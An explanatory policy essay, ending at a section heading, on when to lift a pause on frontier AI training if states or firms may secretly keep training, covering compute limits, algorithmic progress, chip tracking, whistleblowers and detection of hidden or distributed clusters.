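# When to lift a pause on frontier AI training if some parties may be secretly continuing

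## What a conditional pause is and how it can be broken in secret

A conditional pause on frontier AI is a halt, or a cap, on the largest AI training runs that lasts until stated conditions hold. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current models, most of which come from a few companies in the United States and China. Supporters of a pause want time for safety research and regulation to catch up. Critics have objected from the start that a government or company could promise to stop, keep training in secret, and gain an advantage over everyone who kept the promise. This is called covert non-compliance. How much damage it does depends partly on how well the other parties can spy and partly on the terms of the pause.

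### What stops and what keeps running

An AI model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that encode nothing useful. In each step of training, the model processes a batch of text or attempts a batch of tasks, and software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. A frontier training run repeats this step over trillions of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the run uses.

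Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The Nvidia H100, the chip usually used as a unit of computing capacity, performs about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in a real run. At that rate, one H100 would need more than 300 years to train DeepSeek-R1, a thousand would need about four months, and ten thousand would need less than two weeks. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into one data centre or a few closely linked ones.

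Using a finished model to produce an answer, which engineers call inference, takes far less computing than training the model, and most proposals don't restrict it. Scher and colleagues at the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training above a compute limit, require approval and monitoring for a band below it, and let people keep using current AI systems. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes broader restrictions, under which a developer whose model shows dangerous abilities would stop training that model and similar ones, withdraw them from use, and hold back related publications.

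Allowing inference during a pause limits the economic cost, but it also leaves very large clusters of AI chips running lawfully, and some of those chips could train a new model. In October 2026, a group of more than two dozen researchers proposed removing that possibility in the hardware. As the philosopher Wesley Holliday explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of little practical use for training new ones.

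### How a pause ends

A pause can end on a set date or through a lifting condition, which loosens or removes the limits because the danger has fallen. It can also end through a restart trigger, an event such as proof of cheating that frees the other parties to resume training. Secrecy affects each of these differently, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose that two states, Aldova and Brenia, stop all large training runs on 1 January. Aldova has the best models and Brenia is close behind. Brenia opens its data centres to inspectors, except for an undeclared one that holds the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. At the rate assumed above, that data centre performs about 10^25 FLOP of training a month, or two and a half times the total compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

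If the pause expires on 31 December, Aldova resumes training the next day whether or not it suspects anything, and nobody has to prove anything. Brenia has gained a year of hidden work, roughly 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but its head start from the pause stops growing. The weakness is that a fixed end date isn't tied to the danger. Both states may resume knowing no more about safety than when they stopped, and if they extend the pause for that reason, each extension lengthens Brenia's secret run.

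Now suppose the pause lasts until inspectors certify that developers can reliably detect dangerous abilities in a new model. That might take two years or ten, and Brenia's advantage grows the whole time. This gives Brenia a motive to delay certification by disputing the tests or withholding its own safety results. I think drafters could also easily miss that inspectors can examine only the models they know about. If Brenia's hidden model is more capable than any declared one, inspectors may in good faith certify detection methods that were never tested on the most capable model.

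Of the three exits, only the restart trigger addresses cheating directly, but secrecy can disable it. Aldova may resume training once there is a finding, meaning a formal conclusion by a party or an inspectorate that Brenia broke the pause. If nobody discovers the cluster, there is no finding, and Aldova stays bound. Aldova might also restart when Brenia has done nothing wrong, either because it mistakes an ordinary inference centre for a training site or because it wants an excuse to leave.

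Drafters can combine these ways of ending a pause. A pause might end after five years at the latest, earlier if inspectors certify that the danger has fallen, and immediately if cheating is found. The end date limits the loss if the pause should have ended earlier but did not.

### Open breach, secret breach and lawful erosion

Brenia could also break the pause openly, by announcing its withdrawal or by refusing to let inspectors in while its data centres train models. Aldova would then know about the breach and would only have to choose a response. With covert non-compliance, Aldova would not know that the pause had been broken, so it would not know when to respond.

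A pause can become less effective without anyone breaking its rules. Researchers keep finding methods that reach a given ability with less compute (algorithmic progress), so runs below the limit can produce stronger models each year. Companies may also stockpile chips or find better ways to use existing models. A rival's sudden improvement is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

The text of an agreement determines whether research that erodes a pause also violates it. The MIRI agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, defined as AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, because algorithms could still improve under a cap on compute. Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme would have developers stop publishing related research, but they were less sure that developers should stop doing it. A laboratory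 working quietly on better training methods could therefore break the MIRI agreement while complying with a version of coordinated pausing that bans only publication. Extending the ban to research closes this gap, but it also creates a violation that doesn't require a large cluster and is therefore harder to detect.

How a breach can be detected also depends on who is cheating. A company that trains without its government's knowledge has to hide from the police, the tax office and its own employees, and a government that wants the pause to hold has good reason to help find it. Alaga and Schuett's safeguards suit this case. Staff could report a breach to an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator, and an outside body could have the power to read documents and interview employees. A state that runs the secret project itself can use the same institutions to hide it, with police guarding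 the site and officials steering inspectors elsewhere. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the United States and China monitor each other with their own intelligence services, alongside joint inspections.

Aldova may find a hidden cluster in Brenia and have no immediate way to tell whether the government or a rogue firm ordered it. If any hidden cluster allows Aldova to resume training, one rogue firm can end the pause for everybody. But if Aldova can resume only after proving that the Brenian government ordered the cluster, Brenia can blame a firm.

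### From the 2023 letter to the statements of 2026

The best-known early call for a pause was an open letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Later that year, Alaga and Schuett, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed a pause that would depend on test results rather than a length of time.

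Alaga and Schuett's scheme has five steps. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer pauses. The other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the failure and put safeguards in place, and work resumes only when the models reach certain safety thresholds. Such a pause is conditional and can recur each time a model fails. Alaga and Schuett described four versions: a voluntary pause that relies on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor whose contracts require its clients to pause together, and a legal duty to pause.

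Alaga and Schuett cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They did not specify what would count as failing the tests, and they acknowledged that the scheme would have no enforcement by default and would depend on developers' goodwill. They also worried that competitors who agree to pause together might break antitrust law. A developer that skipped the tests, or ran them and didn't report the results, would never trigger the pause.

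The MIRI draft of 2025 proposed an agreement between states rather than companies. Scher and colleagues expected every party to want assurance that the others had no secret projects, and they made providing it a central aim. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and monitor how their owners use them. The halt would last until researchers had developed proper safeguards, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next competitor might catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They conceded that the political will for such a treaty did not exist.

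In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported the company's view that a real pause would need major developers in several countries to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

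By 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for something narrower. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that he wanted Congress to give the US government power to halt development temporarily, and to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train successors. Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Yet in the same essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. The June and November positions are compatible only if verification becomes good enough to address the fear that a rival will carry on.

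A bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in September would go much further and ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban has no lifting condition, but secret training would threaten it as much as it would a conditional pause.

### Where governments stand

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have agreed to a pause that others could verify. The nearest thing to a negotiation, between the United States and China, concerns other matters.

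Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the channel had no start date and that the governments had not specified which incidents it would cover or what information they would share. Either side could one day use such a channel to accuse the other of cheating, but it gives neither the right to inspect the other's data centres.

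Trump's comments at the time suggest that right is far off. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead over China at a year or more, which is at least about double MIRI's estimate. He treated that lead as a reason against the openness that inspections require: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* includes both quotations.

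Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Afterwards he announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The understanding does not limit training. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

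Trump also said on his return that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a shift from his earlier hostility to controls. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could not report their content or a timetable. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. That account does not mention a halt either.

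Britain has the most ambitious multilateral plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, based on human control, openness by developers, independent oversight and keeping AI from bad actors (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). The plan does not aim to stop AI development (Al Bayan, *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*), and so far it is only a British proposal. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

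## Which training is paused, and how the limit ages

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and allows any run below 10^22 FLOP without approval. A run between those limits may start only after on-site inspectors from both the United States and China approve it in writing. The developer must show them the code and data, and may use only techniques on an approved list.

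A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement begins. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. Nobody can recall the published copies, but the stricter limit would make large changes to them illegal.

The draft also requires owners to register any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, and to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. A "cluster" here means chips that share a site, have a fast network connection or work together on one task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

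### Why these numbers

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do. They chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can calculate in advance how much compute a run will use. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, so they set the ban slightly below the scale of strong models of August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP had appeared harmless up to then, and hobbyists are unlikely to reach that scale by accident.

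The 16-chip figure is meant to make a banned run on unregistered chips impractically slow. At 40% utilisation, the share of theoretical speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s need 29 days, and the 10,000 in Brenia's hidden data centre need about three days. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles an H100's speed. Under those assumptions, 16 chips reach the limit in two years.

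The longer the pause lasts, the smaller the clusters that inspectors must be able to find. At 40% utilisation, about 80 H100s can complete a banned run within a year, and 16 can do it within five. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. So even in a one-year pause, the smallest cluster capable of a banned run may be too small to find reliably.

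The 10^24 FLOP limit is cautious, because a violator who wanted to overtake the leading models would probably need a much larger run. Completing 10^26 FLOP within a year, for example, takes about 8,000 H100s, which is close to the size that intelligence services can probably locate. For now, a cluster can be large enough to break the rule but still far too small to threaten the leader, though better training methods narrow that gap every year.

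### Why a fixed limit loosens

If algorithmic progress runs at 3x a year, a developer can train an equally capable model with a third of the compute after one year and a ninth after two. Scher and colleagues take the 3x figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others of models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2x to 6x a year.

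Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain from adding compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, and it averages 0.168 across three families of models. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for the same result therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But k differed widely among the three families, and the plausible range for the yearly factor runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

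The highest of these figures comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It measures something slightly different from the others, namely how quickly others can reach an ability with a smaller run once somebody has reached it with a large one. The analysis traced the smallest run that had achieved each of a series of scores on a widely used index of AI ability between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell by a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of about 60x. The author expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2x and 200x.

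These results are fragile. For individual scores, the rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* range from about 2x to 30,000x a year, and some are based on two or three models. A critic in the comments pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and that many newer models need less training because they do more computing when they answer. But the critic agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up.

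Catch-up is the right measure for estimating when a small hidden cluster could reproduce an existing model's ability, but it is a poor guide to how fast a secret project could move beyond every existing model. Followers often save compute by training on a stronger model's output (distillation), and a project that is ahead of everyone else has no stronger model to train on.

The table shows how each rate would affect the limit in two years. The last two columns are for a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today.

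| Progress per year | What 10^24 FLOP would be worth in today's FLOP | H100s needed to train the same model in 29 days | Time needed with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 1,000 | 5 years |
| 3x | 9 × 10^24 | about 110 | about 7 months |
| 6x | 3.6 × 10^25 | about 28 | about 7 weeks |
| 16x | 2.6 × 10^26 | about 4 | about 1 week |

At 16x a year, a run just below 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, would in two years be equivalent to a run of more than 10^24 FLOP today, which the draft bans. The draft's safety margin is also thin. DeepSeek-V3 used three times the permitted compute, so at 3x a year the margin lasts twelve months. Since the draft dates from 2025, the margin is already gone even on the lowest of the three estimates, and negotiators who adopted the numbers unchanged would permit models at least as strong as DeepSeek-V3.

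Progress may slow under a cap. These rates all come from a period when the largest training runs were growing about 5x a year, and some methods help mainly in large runs. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a decade of new methods may have made runs of 10^16 FLOP only 20x more efficient, while the usual estimate implies 22,000x. At larger scales, most of the measured gain came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that is right, a cap on the size of runs also limits what researchers can gain from new methods.

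The evidence for this is also weak. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and that the results for 10^23 are an extrapolation. Its author thinks much of the recent improvement came from better training data, which a compute cap does not stop. His best guess for the overall rate of improvement is 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, so drafters who plan for 3x are assuming a rate near the favourable end of that range.

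One remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts meet regularly, use a broad set of tests, and lower the limit when a model matches the previous best with less compute. But this only works for progress the panel can see. If Brenia's hidden laboratory finds a method that needs a tenth of the compute and keeps it secret, the panel has no reason to lower the limit, which is then ten times too high for the party that most needs limiting.

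Politics could also block a reduction. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both accept it. Either government could refuse in order to protect its own secret project. Lower limits also mean searching for smaller clusters. To keep pace with progress of 3x a year, the registration threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. At 16x a year, it would have to do so in one year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor them or should try.

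### Other places to draw the line

A limit on capabilities would not age in this way. Developers could train models of any size so long as the models could not, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon. But the tests would come late, because testers can examine a model only after someone has at least partly trained it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of, so they would use tests to adjust a compute limit but not to replace it. A capability limit is also the easiest kind for a secret violator to evade. Brenia could keep its best model away from the testers, or submit one trained to do badly on the tests. It could also stop training a declared model just short of the threshold and finish the work elsewhere.

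Governments could instead cap the number of chips that anyone may hold. Inspectors could then count hardware without needing to know what it was computing. But a chip cap limits how fast someone can train, not how much computation they can use in total, so a patient owner could still complete a large run. The level is also hard to choose. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention regulatory proposals for extra scrutiny of clusters that can perform 10^20 operations a second, the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. Such a cluster could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. A cap low enough to make that run take years would also shut down the data centres that serve existing models to the public. Brenia could evade a chip cap by under-reporting its stock, or by dividing its chips among companies that look independent and combining them later.

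A third approach sets the limit by time. Drafters would first define a dangerous level of ability, then choose limits under which a skilled and well-funded team, starting from the permitted models and chips, would still need at least two or three years to reach it. This interval is called the breakout time. In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, negotiators likewise limited centrifuges and enriched uranium so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. If the parties to an AI pause allowed a stronger model to remain in use, they would have to allow fewer chips to keep the breakout time the same.

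The limit is useful because it is based on what matters when some parties may be cheating, which is whether the others have time to notice. It also justifies tightening the rules whenever a new method shortens the path to dangerous AI, and perhaps withdrawing models that were acceptable before. Scher and colleagues considered a far stricter version in which states would dismantle AI chips and the factories that make them, so that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they thought monitoring could work and wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

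However, drafters have to estimate breakout time, and the estimate depends heavily on algorithmic progress. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods, and a team has 10,000 H100s. Without better methods, the run would take eight years. If methods become 3x more efficient each year, the team would finish soonest by doing research for about two years and then training for eleven months, for a total of 2.9 years. At 6x the total is two years, and at 16x it is eighteen months. AI models that help with research could shorten the total further. Drafters who need one year of warning would therefore have to aim for an estimated breakout time considerably longer than a year.

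Secret training adds another error, because inspectors measure the distance from the best model they know about. If they have set the limits to give three years of warning and Brenia has been training in secret for two, only one year may be left, and inspectors would find no sign of this in the declared data centres.

### The case for restricting research too

Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute limit "will not pause AI development", even if it is lower than what developers commonly use, because data and algorithms keep improving. He still uses such a limit as the basis for an agreement, partly because the parties can raise it in steps as the danger falls.

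Ho and colleagues estimate that leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, on a scale where the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading models of 2023 and 2025, is about one unit. With training compute held constant, models would still gain about 0.3 units a year, or somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. On the central estimate, a cap would roughly halve the pace, and developers who obeyed it could still make an advance as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in three and a half years. The effect of scale described above might lengthen that time.

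The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose address this objection. They cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered clusters, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. They don't cover research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery. Besides the steady yearly gains, the restrictions are needed to guard against sudden ones. The transformer alone cut the computing needed by about 7x, or roughly two years of progress at the 3x rate, and another discovery like it could undermine the limit with little warning. Some other approach to AI might need far less computing from the start.

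In the breakout example, a research ban that worked perfectly would mean the team with 10,000 H100s needed the full eight years instead of 2.9. No ban would work perfectly, since Brenia's hidden laboratory could carry on its own research. But it would lose access to new published work from everyone else, which is a real handicap because most laboratories build on each other's methods. The drawback for Aldova is that its own researchers would also stop, so they could no longer judge from their own progress how far a hidden rival might have got.

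Restricting research has considerable drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues call it "normally a bad idea". Governments would have to decide which work on machine learning advances general AI and which serves a harmless application, and revise that boundary as the field changes. They would also have to penalise people for studying or teaching restricted subjects. In the United States this could conflict with the right to free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it, but it is still unsettled whether the constitution permits this, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. A state that tracks researchers can also misuse the information, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their draft could help an authoritarian government.

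The number of people a research ban covers depends on how widely governments draw the boundary. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A large secret programme would need many of the leading companies' technical staff, and others might notice their absence from public work. A small team would not stand out in this way, so checking a research ban requires interviews and informants as well as searches for data centres.

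## How hidden training could be found

Brenia could continue forbidden work in an undeclared data centre, across many small sites joined by ordinary internet connections, in a declared data centre whose operator claims to be serving users, or in a laboratory whose research needs few chips. An undeclared data centre needs thousands of chips that somebody made and sold, a lot of electricity, and staff who might talk. A research team with eight chips may leave almost no evidence beyond what its members know.

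*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into checking that what an owner has declared is true and permitted, and checking that the owner has left nothing out. The second is much harder, because an inspector can visit a declared data centre and compare it with the declaration, but has to infer from other evidence that no hidden one exists.

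### Following the chips

The search for a hidden data centre can start at the factories that make AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips rather than searching for secret buildings. One model can increasingly be trained across several data centres, so any single building reveals less, while the supply of chips passes through very few companies. One of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

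Inspectors would work out how many chips the factories had produced, then subtract those counted in declared data centres and an allowance for broken chips. The rest would be missing. Cameras at the declared sites would show whether chips left, and inspectors at the factories would check that new chips went only to licensed customers. Scher and Thiergart think physical counts could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in.

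Later, chips could report their location. Servers at known places would send signals to a chip and time its replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, each delay would set a maximum distance between the chip and the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make a chip in one country appear to be in another. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to need better-protected chips, or a second processor beside each existing chip.

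An accurate count of AI chips requires accurate production figures. The records of Nvidia and TSMC would cover most of the chips, but China also designs and makes its own, through companies such as Huawei and SMIC. American inspectors would need access to the Chinese factories and to reliable records of what those factories made before the pause.

### How many chips are already missing

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes a US-Chinese agreement that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text. Most of these chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and investigators could trace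 the rest through chip companies' customer records.

The project has also said that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that owners could declare. This is separate from the 98.5%, which is the share of chips that governments would find if one of them was hiding some. The project's 80% range for the share of the world's capacity that China could secretly divert is 0.1% to 1.4%, assuming China had a year to prepare and the US responded competently. Finding 98.5% would leave 1.5% hidden, which is close to the pessimistic end of that range.

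The best evidence about missing chips comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI's researchers estimated the number of missing chips from both the export and import sides. On the export side, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists believe went missing and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of them. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Bloomberg's reporting suggested that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips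 in its data centres than it had imported. Most of these allegations remain unproven in court.

The researchers then had to guess what share of smuggling ever comes to light. They chose a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. With 300,000 known smuggled chips, the total would be 375,000 if investigators find 80% of them and 3 million if they find 10%, before any allowance for false allegations. As a cross-check, the researchers multiplied the estimated number of dealers inside China by their typical sales. This gave a median of about 700,000 chips, compared with about 530,000 from the export side.

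Earlier estimates look similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But these estimates are not independent, so their agreement adds less confidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model.

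If Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was 3% of the world's total, that total was about 22 million. The AI Futures Project expects 1.5% to escape tracking, which would be 330,000, or half the smuggled chips alone. If every smuggled chip stayed hidden, the governments would be able to track about 97% of the world's capacity, or between 93% and 99% across Epoch AI's range. To track 98.5% on the median estimate, they would have to find at least half the smuggled chips, even if they lost track of no others.

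The claim of 98.5% is plausible only if Beijing really cooperates. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and many of the buyers are probably ordinary companies that would declare their chips if Beijing ordered a count. But the smugglers used front companies, so Nvidia's customer records would not lead investigators to these buyers, and the United States would have to rely on Chinese declarations to count their chips.

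A small percentage can also be a large number of chips. At the assumed 40% utilisation, 330,000 H100s in one place could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about nine days. Smuggled chips are scattered among many owners, and gathering them would create new traces, but a state would need only about 10,000 of them to equip Brenia's hidden data centre.

### Power, buildings and people

If chips are missing, investigators have to find where they are running. Epoch AI already estimates the power and computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and knowledge of how companies build such sites. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using satellite images as one of several ways to monitor future AI agreements.

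Electricity use gives a rough idea of what such methods can find. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 need about 140 megawatts and a major grid connection. Brenia's 10,000 need 14 megawatts, as much as a large factory. Sixteen need 22 kilowatts, roughly the draw of three home car chargers. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a data centre of a given computing capacity becomes easier to hide over time. Epoch AI also studies companies that file permits and rarely conceal their sites, whereas a secret project could move into an existing industrial or military building, where a satellite would show no new construction.

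Intelligence services can also look for unusual payments, recruitment or chip rentals, and can intercept messages. How precise the resulting estimates would be is uncertain. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online analysis, puts the median error of past intelligence estimates of covert military assets at about 15%. It predicts that chips would be easier to count than missiles, but that it would still be hard to know whether China had diverted 5% of its computing capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, China had the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so 5% would be about 100,000.

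Harack, Trager and colleagues also say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, without a rival's help, satellites and spies can reveal the broad outlines of its investment in chips and power but cannot reliably show what the chips are computing.

Staff who know about a secret training project could report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are. Suppose each member of staff has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is then 18% with 20 staff, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. If Brenia selects its staff so carefully that each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report from 500 staff falls to 39%.

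Rewards and protection could make informants more likely to report hidden training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper suggests that an offer of asylum could also cover an informant's family.

Informants also need a safe way to communicate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a state might block or alter their messages. As one protection, the other side's inspectors could meet every employee for the same length of time, so that a long meeting doesn't reveal who is an informant. This is impractical at companies such as TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees. It also works only at declared organisations, because inspectors can't summon the staff of a site they don't know about.

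A tip or a satellite image usually gives only grounds for suspicion. A challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a named site at short notice, can turn suspicion into proof. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China the right to challenge inspections. Scher would let an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve searches of properties and computers. He notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows short-notice inspections that a state may not refuse, although no state has ever requested one.

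### Many small sites

A violator could avoid needing a large data centre by using distributed training, in which many sites each process different data and combine their results over the internet. This is slower than using one data centre, because internet connections carry far less data than the cables between AI chips, but no individual site looks like a frontier project.

The 2025 MIRI draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so it already prohibits evading its limits by spreading chips across sites. It also counts chips as one cluster if they are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than almost any home connection and slower than AI hardware normally uses. But a violator could still divide thousands of chips into groups that each fell below the registration threshold. If inspectors found one group, its owner could deny any link to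 the others.

One of MIRI's researchers built a simulator to find out how well this would work. It extrapolates the efficiency of distributed training in published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains. The work led MIRI to add a memory limit to the definition of a registered cluster. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the total in 16 H100s, even if its chips were too slow to exceed the computing limit.

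Memory matters because the chips must hold the model and other data during training. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could previously hold a large model and still fall below the computing threshold. In the simulation, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and requires five times as many sites. MIRI estimates that the violator would need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians to install and maintain the equipment. Any technician might report the project, and an inspector who found one site might trace its internet traffic to others. MIRI concludes that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret.

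That conclusion is hard to assess because the published summary gives the relative increases without the underlying cost, the assumed size of the training run or a margin of error. The full research report was still forthcoming in April 2026. MIRI was also testing its own proposal. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume, more pessimistically, that distributed training will soon lose very little efficiency, and conclude that monitoring must cover small data centres as well as large ones. If their assumption is right, the extra cost that MIRI calculated may shrink.

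Moreover, only frontier-scale models would need tens of thousands of sites. Five sites with 16 chips each could supply the about 80 H100s needed to complete the smallest banned run within a year if the slow connections between sites didn't delay training, though in practice a violator might need a few more sites. The memory limit makes a distributed rival to the leading models much harder to hide, but it does little to expose the smallest banned runs. Baker and colleagues likewise limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

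### Telling training from serving users

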